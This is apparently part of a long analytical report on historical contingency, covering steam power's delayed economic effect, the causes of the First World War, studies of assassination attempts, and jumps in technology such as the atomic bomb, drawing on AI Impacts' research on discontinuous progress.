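
### Eighty years from Watt's patent to steam's largest effect

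Economists class steam as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. One part of that contribution comes from having more engines. It equals the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. The other part comes from engines getting cheaper to run.

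Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew quickly, by 4.3 percent a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so this growth added only about 0.004 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew only a little faster, by 5.2 percent a year, but the engines' share of national income had risen to 1.2 percent and their contribution was fifteen times as large. The totals below also include the gains from cheaper power and the railways.

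| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, twice as long as for electricity in the United States. In his 2004 version, steam's impact peaks about a hundred years after the invention.

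The delay had technical causes. Watt's engines used steam at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. For the same work, the older Newcomen engine needed about 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine 12.5, and a high-pressure engine of the mid-19th century 5. High pressure required stronger boilers, and mills had no economical boiler of this kind before the 1840s. Water wheels were still good value. In 1800 they supplied 120,000 horsepower while steam supplied 35,000, and steam did not catch up until 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

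These figures leave out the knock-on effects of steam, such as letting factories move into towns, where they could benefit from having other firms nearby. Crafts argues that such effects were negligible before 1850, because canals had already made large industrial towns possible and inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. After 1850 they were probably larger, which would make the delay look even longer. He also warns that his method measures what steam contributed, not how fast Britain would have grown without it, because investors would have put the money into something else, perhaps more canals and water wheels.

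Crafts's results also make it hard to attribute the falling importance of land mainly to the steam engine, as Bouscasse and colleagues do. There were too few engines in 1800 to explain much of the early decline. Coal is a more likely explanation. In 1700, before the first successful steam engine, England and Wales already got about half of their energy from coal, mostly by burning it for heat.

### The explanations and how they depend on one another

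Five explanations of British industrialisation have dominated recent debate. Their advocates often present them as rivals, but each depends on conditions that the others describe.

Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) argues that machines that replaced labour with fuel and equipment were profitable in Britain first because British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap. Suppose a spinning machine costs £3 a year to own and saves 100 days of work. At a wage of a shilling a day, it saves £5 and is worth buying, but at sixpence a day it saves £2.50 and isn't. Allen traces the high wages and the coal trade to the growth of commerce and of London in the 17th century. His theory explains why someone would want such a machine, but not why there were people able to design one.

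Joel Mokyr offers an explanation of where the designers came from. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he argues that educated Europeans had come to believe that systematic knowledge could improve practical life, and that societies, lectures and cheap books brought natural philosophers together with manufacturers. This process depended directly on printing, and also on people who could turn a drawing into a working machine.

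*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), by Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, compares the counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew most in counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics, such as makers of watches and tools, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. This poses a problem for Allen's theory, as does Harley's observation that textiles moved from the south of England to the cheaper north. However, Allen's theory compares countries, and a firm in an expensive country may well look for its cheapest region. The wage data provide more direct evidence against him. Stephenson has found from account books that the London building wages Allen used included the contractors' cut, so workers took home perhaps a fifth to a third less.

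Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) argues that Britain and the richest parts of China were both running short of land for food, fuel and fibre in the 18th century. Britain escaped this shortage because it had conveniently located coal and could draw on American land worked by enslaved people. Pomeranz calculates that by 1830, replacing Britain's imported cotton with wool would have taken some 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Only a country with machines to spin it could use that much raw cotton.

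In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and its companion volumes, Deirdre McCloskey argues that material causes of this sort are far too small and too common in history to explain what followed. In her account, people in Holland and then in Britain began to speak of traders and inventors with respect, and left them free to try things out. The change in talk is real, but it is hard to date, which makes her explanation hard to test against a growth series. William Ashworth, writing in the same collection as Stephenson, complains that she and Mokyr flatter Britain by passing over tariffs, the navy and forced labour.

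The development of the steam engine itself drew on nearly all of these streams. London had outgrown its supply of firewood and bought coal from the north-east, so miners dug deeper and their pits flooded. From 1712 mine owners pumped out the water with Newcomen engines, which burned a lot of coal, but this hardly mattered at a pithead, where coal was plentiful. Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, found out why the engine wasted so much heat. But he could not get an accurate enough cylinder for his own design until the 1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson adapted a machine for boring cannon. Engineers later developed the locomotive on colliery wagonways.

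### The Netherlands, France and the Yangzi delta

Three other places had some of the same conditions. The entries below are rough judgements about the mid-18th century, and specialists would dispute several of them.

| Condition | Britain | Netherlands | France | Yangzi delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear labour | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cheap coal close to industry | yes | no | in a few places | no |
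| Experimental science and technical books | yes | yes | yes | little |
| Many metalworking mechanics | yes | some | some | few |
| Overseas colonies | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Public respect for trade | yes | yes | disputed | disputed |

The Netherlands is the hardest case for McCloskey. It respected commerce earlier than Britain did and had high wages, excellent finance and a productive countryside, but its growth faded after the 17th century and factories became common only after about 1850. The Dutch burned peat and imported coal, which fits the coal half of Allen's theory. The case counts against the wage half if Mokyr was right in his first book, *Industrialization in the Low Countries* (1976), that high wages left Dutch manufacturers too little profit to reinvest, while neighbouring Belgium, which had cheap labour and coal, industrialised first. Allen would answer that Belgium adopted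 the machines after the British had improved them enough to be profitable even at low wages. That is reasonable, but it narrows his theory to one about where people invented the machines.

The French case is evidence against the view that the inventions drove 18th-century growth. Komlos reports that French output per head grew as impressively as Britain's during that century, though mechanised spinning remained rare in France. Allen cites figures of about 20,000 spinning jennies, which were early hand-driven machines, in England by the end of the 1780s and about 900 in France. French chemists and engineers were at least as good as British ones, so formal science can't explain the difference in adoption. Lower French wages might explain it, and so might a shortage of mechanics, since French officials went to some trouble to recruit British ones. The obstacle was temporary, as spinners in Alsace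 and Switzerland had nearly caught up with Lancashire by the 1830s.

The Yangzi delta, around modern Shanghai, had fine textiles, busy markets and intensive farming. Pomeranz judged its living standards in 1750 to be equal to England's, which would leave coal and colonies to explain nearly all of the later gap. China's main coalfields were far away in the north-west, and many of the mines there were dry, so miners had little reason to develop a pump. Later work has weakened the claim that living standards were equal. *Before the Great Divergence?* (Bozhong Li and Jan Luiten van Zanden, 2012) found that income per head in one part of the delta in the 1820s was only about half the Dutch level. Farms there were as productive as those in the Netherlands, but industry and services were well behind. The delta therefore lacked too many of the conditions at once for a comparison with England to show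 which of them mattered.

None of the three comparisons changes one condition and holds the rest constant, as the comparison between dockworkers on the two American coasts nearly did. They can show that no single condition was enough, but they are much weaker evidence on whether every condition was necessary.

### Whether a necessary cause can explain little

The model of Bouscasse and colleagues shows how a condition can matter enormously in combination and not at all alone. In it, the long-run gain in the logarithm of wages, compared with an economy that has no productivity growth, is

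μ/(α·γ)

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the weight of land, and γ is the response of population growth to income. They estimate γ at 0.09 when they allow for changes in the number of days people worked. With land at its pre-industrial weight of 0.49, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade eventually doubles wages, and growth of 6 percent multiplies them by 4. If land's weight falls to 0.22, their figure for 1860 in this version, growth of 3 percent multiplies wages by about 4.5. With both changes together, wages rise 19-fold. And if productivity doesn't grow at all, the falling weight of land does nothing for wages in the long run.

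Coal fits this pattern. Britain probably could not have reached its output of 1850 without coal, which then provided more than ten times as much energy as all other sources together. But the coal had been in the ground throughout the centuries when English productivity stood still, and people had burned it since the Middle Ages. A condition that was present both before and after a change cannot explain its timing. Coal also cannot explain differences between counties if they could all buy it by sea or canal, which may be why Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda find so little effect of living near a coalfield.

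Whether a condition was necessary also depends on the stage of industrialisation. Arkwright's first mills ran on horses and then on water, and for sixty years after 1769 Britain could have mechanised much of its spinning without steam engines. Later, a shortage of good river sites would have limited growth. Collins's bottleneck of rare conditions therefore describes how growth was sustained better than how it began.

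The inventors themselves look much easier to replace. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt had patented spinning by rollers in 1738, though their machine worked badly, and in 1785 a court cancelled Arkwright's patent after witnesses testified that he had taken the idea from others. Watt had fewer close rivals, but steam added so little to growth before 1830 that delaying his engine by ten or twenty years would barely have changed the national figures.

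## The outbreak of the First World War

Britain could probably have industrialised without Watt or Arkwright, but the First World War might not have happened without Gavrilo Princip. On 28 June 1914, Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Within six weeks, all but one of Europe's great powers were at war. History News Network's *Of Butterflies and Tipping Points* compares the shooting to the butterfly of chaos theory, whose wingbeat grows into a hurricane, and attributes nine million deaths and the collapse of four empires to it. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) traces the consequences of the war further, to the Russian Revolution, Hitler, the Second World War and the Cold War. The Soviet state lasted until 1991, well beyond Collins's window of 30 to 50 years.

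### From Sarajevo to a general war

Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908 had angered neighbouring Serbia and many Bosnian Serbs. Six young men waited along Archduke Franz Ferdinand's route with weapons that officers in Serbian military intelligence had supplied. One threw a bomb, which bounced off the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. Franz Ferdinand went on to the town hall and then decided to visit a wounded officer in hospital. His staff changed the route, but nobody told the driver, who took a wrong turn. When he stopped to back up, the car was a few feet from Princip, one of the six, who fired twice and killed the archduke and his wife, Sophie. The Washington Times (2014) lists some of the ways Princip might have failed: the pistol could have jammed, the driver could have kept going, or the archduke could have left Sarajevo after the bomb.

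The shooting gave Austria-Hungary a reason to attack Serbia and killed Franz Ferdinand, one of the main opponents of an attack. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, had proposed war with Serbia about 25 times in 1913, and Franz Ferdinand had repeatedly argued against him.

| Date (1914) | Step |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support |
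| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia, Serbia's protector, orders general mobilisation |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France, Russia's ally |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

The last four steps took less than a week, largely because of Germany's war plan. German generals expected to fight France and Russia at once and meant to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day of negotiation left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also sent the German army through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to defend. A quarrel in the Balkans therefore led Germany to attack France and Belgium, which had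 no part in it.

### The case that another trigger would have come

Lebow writes that until recently, most historians thought of Europe in 1914 as dry kindling that any match could have lit. The great powers had formed two blocs, with Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on one side and France and Russia, loosely joined by Britain, on the other. Four crises had already raised fears of a general war: two over Morocco (1905–06 and 1911), one over Bosnia (1908–09), and one during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, in which Serbia nearly doubled its territory.

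According to Washington Free Beacon's *War and Responsibility*, Princip and his companions were also easy to replace, and the same network had tried to kill the governor of Bosnia six months earlier. But the governor's death, unlike Franz Ferdinand's, would not have removed an opponent of war from the court in Vienna. *War and Responsibility* cites the historians James Joll and Gordon Martel, who could find no earlier assassination in living memory that had provoked a major international crisis. When King George I of Greece was shot dead in Salonica in March 1913, during the First Balkan War, the great powers stayed at peace. Austria-Hungary, with German support, chose to make a crisis of Franz Ferdinand's assassination.

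*Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) compares several explanations of the war, including William Thompson's theory of interlocking rivalries. Thompson defines a strategic rivalry as a relationship in which two states see each other as threatening competitors. Austria-Hungary had rivalries with Serbia and Russia, and Germany had rivalries with Russia, France and Britain. When rivalries connect, a dispute in one makes the others more dangerous. Thompson compares the result to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system accident, a failure that spreads through many closely linked parts. Nobody can predict which part of such a system will fail first, but failures keep occurring. Thompson therefore accepts that the war had several interacting causes and an unpredictable trigger, but thinks the rivalries made triggers likely.

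The historian Paul Schroeder reaches a similar conclusion by asking what could have kept the peace. He argues that the rules the great powers followed in foreign policy made it almost impossible for their leaders to do everything needed to avoid war. But the same powers had kept the peace through four crises in the previous nine years, under much the same rules.

### Lebow's three chains

Lebow's *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000) is the best-known argument that the war was not inevitable. He traced the war to three largely independent chains of causes, which made leaders in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg willing to take greater risks at about the same time. The Germans feared that Russian rearmament would soon make a two-front war unwinnable. The Austro-Hungarians feared that Slavic nationalism would break up their empire. Russia had backed down over Bosnia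 in 1909, and its ministers thought they could not back down again.

In Lebow's account, most other provocations would not have had the same effect. The murder outraged the emperors of both Austria-Hungary and Germany and silenced Franz Ferdinand. The crisis that followed let the German chancellor present the war to German socialists as a defence against Russia. The opportunity for war was also brief. As Goertz and Levy summarise the argument, within three years shifts in power would have left Germany unable to fight a two-front war.

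The structural view is much stronger if the dangerous conditions were going to last another ten years rather than three. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a serious crisis came every two years, as it roughly had since 1905, and that each had a 20 percent chance of ending in general war. Four crises in a row would then pass without general war 41 percent of the time, so the record before 1914 would not be surprising. Another ten years would have brought five more crises and a 67 percent chance of war. Three years would have brought only one or two crises, and a 20 or 36 percent chance of war.

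Jack Levy draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He argues that German leaders understood their position was getting worse and, without the assassination, would have created another pretext while they still could. If this had raised the chance of war to 50 percent in each crisis, the overall chance would have been 50 percent with one crisis and 75 percent with two.

The evidence on German intentions is mixed. At a meeting in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, asked for a delay of a year and a half, until the summer of 1914. The historian Fritz Fischer, who blamed the war on German ambitions, treated this meeting as evidence of a plan. However, Germany made few economic or diplomatic preparations for war afterwards, and it did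 not use the Balkan crisis of the time, which would have been a suitable pretext. Levy's prediction is plausible, but it requires German leaders to have done something by 1917 that they had not done by June 1914. Lebow's deadline also applies only to a war that Germany would start, and a stronger Russia might have started a different one.

Lebow also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that the war was inevitable. People raise their estimate of an event's probability once it has happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Scholars also build their reputations by proposing new explanations of famous events, and as these accumulate, the event seems to have had more causes than it needed. When Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had taken part in ending the Cold War, almost all of them said that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they insisted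 that important steps, such as German unification, could easily have failed without their own skill and connections.

Lebow also argues that if the war had been inevitable, people at the time should have been able to see the causes. Many military men expected a war, but diplomats and businessmen were often optimistic, and books arguing for each view became best-sellers. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because contemporaries can miss a real cause. In the earlier example, the state's interest bill would lead to default whether or not anyone had read the accounts.

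### Whether all the causes were needed or any one was enough

The war had many causes, but that does not mean it was bound to happen unless some of them could have produced it without the others. If all of them had to be present at once, each additional cause made the war less likely.

Suppose that a general war needs three conditions, such as a German government that fears the future, an Austro-Hungarian government that wants to crush Serbia, and a Russian government that will not back down. Each is present in 30 percent of years, independently of the others. All three are then present in

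0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 percent of years, about one year in 37. If any one of the three were enough by itself, war would be possible in 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent of years. Both versions have the same three causes, and a historian could document each of them equally well. But war is about 24 times as likely in any given year in the second version as in the first.

As with Collins's bottleneck, the number of chances also matters. If the conditions varied independently from year to year, they would have a 94 percent chance of coinciding at least once in a century, but only a 24 percent chance in ten years. There was only one European system of great powers, and Lebow thinks the conditions could have coincided there within a window of three years.

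These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. Suppose that Germany's fear is still present in 30 percent of years, but that Austria-Hungary wants to crush Serbia in 60 percent of those years because it can count on German support. Suppose also that when both conditions hold, Russia refuses to back down 80 percent of the time. All three then coincide in 14.4 percent of years, more than five times as often as before.

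The rivalries Thompson describes would link the conditions in this way, and some of the links are well documented. Russia rearmed partly in response to its humiliation over Bosnia, and its rearmament in turn frightened Berlin. Serbia's gains in the Balkan Wars alarmed Vienna and made Serbia a more valuable friend to Russia. The claim that the conditions were "largely independent" is therefore the weakest part of Lebow's argument. Even so, linked conditions that coincide in 14 percent of years fall far short of making war inevitable.

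### Clark and the decisions of July

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) examines how the war came about more than why. Clark follows ministers, generals and ambassadors in Belgrade, Vienna, Berlin, St Petersburg, Paris and London, who often did not know who was making policy in the other capitals, or even in their own. He argues that France and Russia had tied their alliance to Balkan quarrels before 1914, so that an attack on Serbia could bring both into a war. He also thinks relations between the two blocs had been improving in some ways, and that the war was improbable until it happened. Critics such as the historians John Röhl and Annika Mombauer object that by spreading responsibility so widely, he understates how far Austria-Hungary and Germany went in risking a war.

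Several decisions in July could plausibly have gone differently. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed an attack on Serbia for the first two weeks. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum and wrote that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary should occupy Belgrade and stop there, but his chancellor passed this on late and in a weaker form. Levy thinks German leaders would not have supported Austria-Hungary as they did if they had not expected Britain to stay out. A clear British warning in early July might therefore have stopped the crisis, but the British cabinet was too divided to give one.

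British neutrality could also have changed the form of the war. As Goertz and Levy recount, the historian Niall Ferguson has argued that if Britain had stayed out, Germany would have won a limited war on the Continent and settled for leading a European federation. In his view, this would probably have prevented the Bolshevik Revolution and the Second World War. His argument depends on a victorious Germany keeping its aims modest, but its government was already drawing up plans for annexations in September 1914.

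Clark's account weakens the structural view, but it also limits how much the shooting can explain. If governments could still have avoided war a month later, Princip's two shots made war possible but not certain. Ferguson found that the London bond market showed little alarm until late July, several weeks after the assassination, which suggests that investors also thought war could be avoided. People could date the start of the war as soon as it came, but very few identified 28 June as a turning point at the time.

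### Comparing assassinations with near misses

Nobody can rerun 1914 to see what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived, but luck has often decided whether attempts to assassinate leaders succeeded. In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this luck to test whether single events change history. They searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups, as well as plots that the police uncovered in advance. They found 298 attempts. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

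Comparing countries before and after an assassination would be misleading, because people try to kill leaders in troubled times. In any given year, a leader has a 2.4 percent chance of facing an attempt, and war adds 2.8 percentage points. Jones and Olken instead compared successful attacks with failed ones. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him, because bad weather had prevented him from flying and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed bystanders. Neither country's politics decided the outcome. In simplified form, the comparison is

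y = β·S + γ·X + ε

where y is the change in a country's institutions or its involvement in war, S is 1 if the leader died and 0 if not, X covers other factors such as the weapon, and ε is everything else. If luck separates deaths from escapes, β is the effect of killing a leader rather than missing.

As a check, Jones and Olken compared the two groups of countries in the year before the attack on eight measures, including democracy, war, energy use and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight comparisons is unsurprising. But guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time and bombs only 7 percent, so Jones and Olken controlled for the type of weapon in their estimates.

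| Outcome | Effect of a death compared with a miss (percentage points) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Move to democracy by the following year | +13 | autocracies |
| Share of later changes of leader that are lawful | +19 | autocracies |
| Intense war continues | −25 | countries in wars with over 1,000 battle deaths |
| Smaller conflict intensifies | +33 | countries in conflicts with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year, since 1946 |
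| New war begins | no effect found | countries at peace |

The results on democracy are the most reliable, partly because two separate datasets support them. Ten years after an attempt, countries that had been autocracies were still 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies if the leader had died. The effect on that measure was much weaker after twenty years. Killing the leader of a democracy had no effect on its institutions, presumably because laws, courts and parliaments limit how much depends on one person. The two effects on existing wars are only marginally significant.

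About three-quarters of assassination attempts failed, and failures seem to have moved countries slightly away from democracy. Jones and Olken estimate that, averaged over successes and failures, an attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by only about 3 percentage points. Luck could therefore change one country's course considerably, even though attempts had little effect on average. This is compatible with Collins's theory, since even ten years of democracy falls well within his time window.

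The study is less informative about war. Jones and Olken write that their results, taken literally, suggest that the First World War might have begun even if Princip had missed. But their data do not include Franz Ferdinand, because he was the heir, not the ruler. An average can also hide a rare but enormous effect. If one assassination in fifty started a war that would not otherwise have happened, the chance of war would rise by 2 percentage points, far too little to detect with 59 deaths. The study also records only whether a country was at war, not how large the war was.

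In a more speculative analysis, Jones and Olken compare years with assassination attempts to similar years without them. Countries at peace became more likely to enter conflict after both successful and failed attempts. This may only mean that people attack leaders when war is already approaching. But if the attempts themselves provoked conflict, Austria-Hungary might have used the morning's failed bombing as its reason to confront Serbia, even if Franz Ferdinand had survived to argue against war.

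## The atomic bomb and other abrupt jumps in technology

Technology offers stronger evidence than assassination does that single events matter. On 16 July 1945 American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and within a month American aircraft had dropped two more, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), chemical explosives had improved from about 0.5 to 2 on this measure over roughly a thousand years, and the early atomic bombs reached about 4,500.

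At the old rate of a fourfold gain every thousand years, the rise from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses more exact data and puts the figure at about 7,000 years. AI Impacts, whose researchers include Katja Grace, studies past technologies for clues about how AI may develop.

### Why the first bombs were so powerful

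Chemical explosives get their energy from the forces that bind atoms together, while nuclear ones get it from the much stronger forces inside the nucleus. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy in different materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million. Nothing on her list falls between its richest chemical fuel, hydrogen, at 142, and its poorest nuclear source, at about 580,000. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 times its own weight. It used only a tiny part of the nuclear advantage because only about a kilogram of its plutonium split.

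The bomb also depended on a threshold. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the metal, and others split further nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n rounds, the total number of splits from one starting nucleus is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

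If k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is 0.9, a chain that starts with one fission never exceeds a total of 10, too few to notice. If k is 2, the total reaches 2.4 × 10²⁴ after 80 rounds, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole explosion takes less than a millionth of a second.

A small lump of metal loses most of its neutrons through its surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so k rises with size, and the critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1. Someone who slowly added uranium to a pile would see almost no effect and then a very large one, like the state in the first section whose interest bill grew with little visible effect until it defaulted. Grace concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little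 on them every year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

In a comment on Grace's article, the writer Gwern objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. For example, if the metal blows apart ten rounds of fission early, the bomb releases only about a thousandth of its energy. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon equal to 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still some 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

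The first atomic bombs were usable weapons partly because nuclear material was scarce. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post from AI Impacts, argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible and that the bomb is the clearest exception. In the discussion below the post, its author compares the bomb with the laser, which had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier light sources. The first laser was still not very useful, because researchers could build one cheaply and improve it later. The bomb's designers had too little uranium and plutonium to use any on a bulky device that merely proved the principle. A reader replied that the Hiroshima bomb was itself a crude prototype, yet it far surpassed every conventional bomb. The two points are compatible, since physics made a large jump likely and scarcity ruled out a clumsier first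 version. Few technologies meet both conditions, so the bomb is a poor model for those whose weak versions are already useful, perhaps including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

### What the Manhattan Project depended on

The bomb resulted from several lines of work, of which physics was the longest-running. Ernest Rutherford inferred the existence of the nucleus in 1911, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. According to Grace, most physicists did not think a bomb plausible until about 1939.

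Refugees from fascism did much to turn the discovery into a weapons programme. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. In Britain in 1940, Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but it persuaded the British government that a bomb was practical. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his wife, ran the first nuclear reactor.

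The United States began its crash programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. AI Impacts cites a cost of about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, of which 90 percent went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Enriching uranium by several methods at once took about half the money. Other countries' later programmes cost much less, which suggests that the Americans paid heavily for speed. Only a rich country whose territory was safe from bombing could have done this during a world war.

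Germany knew about nuclear fission and had some excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, but it had driven out many others. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by information from spies, and Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. These later bombs are weaker evidence of independent invention than the separate origins of farming, since everyone after August 1945 knew that a bomb would work. But they show that several states could build one once they had the factories and the will.

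When the first atomic bomb was built, and by which country, depended heavily on chance. Grace thinks physics and spending cannot explain at least one coincidence, the discovery of fission just before the largest war in history. Fermi's group in Rome had probably split uranium in 1934 without recognising it. If they had understood their result, Germany would have had five years of peace to work on a bomb, and Szilard and Fermi might have struggled to interest any other government in funding one. The size of the jump in explosive power depended much less on chance, because any first bomb would have drawn on the same nuclear energy.

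People also recognised this turning point faster than almost any other in this report. A few physicists saw the danger within weeks of the discovery of fission, and newspapers around the world announced an atomic age within days of Hiroshima.

### Power per dollar and per aircraft

AI Impacts concludes that the atomic bomb was not clearly an improvement in explosive power per dollar. It estimates that, at 2014 prices, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, and the same power from ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost $5,600. The bomb's figure rises to $111,000 per ton when development costs are included and spread across the nine bombs built by 1946.

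The evidence for this is weak. The price of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks a pilot what his cargo cost, and the pilot answers about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the bomb casings, and AI Impacts found no long price series from which to work out a trend. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. A B-29 could lift about 9 tons, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights instead of one.

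Explosive power is also an imperfect measure of destruction. On the night of 9 March 1945, some 280 B-29s set fire to Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries and killed perhaps 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. The atomic bomb was therefore hardly a jump in deaths per raid, but it increased deaths per aircraft nearly three hundredfold.

A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that power per dollar was chosen to make the bomb look ordinary, and that anyone who tries enough measures will find one that shows smooth progress for every invention. This is a good objection to the claim that all progress is smooth, though AI Impacts also reports the 7,000-year jump. The same objection applies to people looking for jumps, who can also try measures until they find one that shows a jump. A claim that a technology made a jump is incomplete until it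 names a measure and explains why that measure matters.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in years of earlier progress. If a quantity was y₀ at its last reading in year t₀, had been rising by r a year, and reaches y₁ in year t₁, the jump is

J = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

Suppose a machine could process 600 units five years ago, the figure had been rising by 2 a year, and a new design processes 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the method compares percentage growth instead. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years, large if it is worth more, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend rather than from a few scattered readings.

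Grace reports ten events that produced large, robust jumps. The sizes below come mostly from the project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020).

| Event | Measure | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
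| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of passengers | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | power per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
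| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust but worth less than a century of progress, and 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be surprising. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her article and 38 later on, which matches the project's main page. At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32 percent of the trends. On average, such jumps made up about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

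These rates are upper bounds on how common jumps are in similar technologies, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward, and studied the ones with usable data. Four of the ten large cases concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so they are not ten independent examples. Even in this selected set of trends, about 86 percent of progress came from outside the large, robust jumps. That is fairly strong evidence that technology usually advances by smaller steps.

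The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher expects to continue. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, as AI Impacts assumes, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures nobody built a larger one than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

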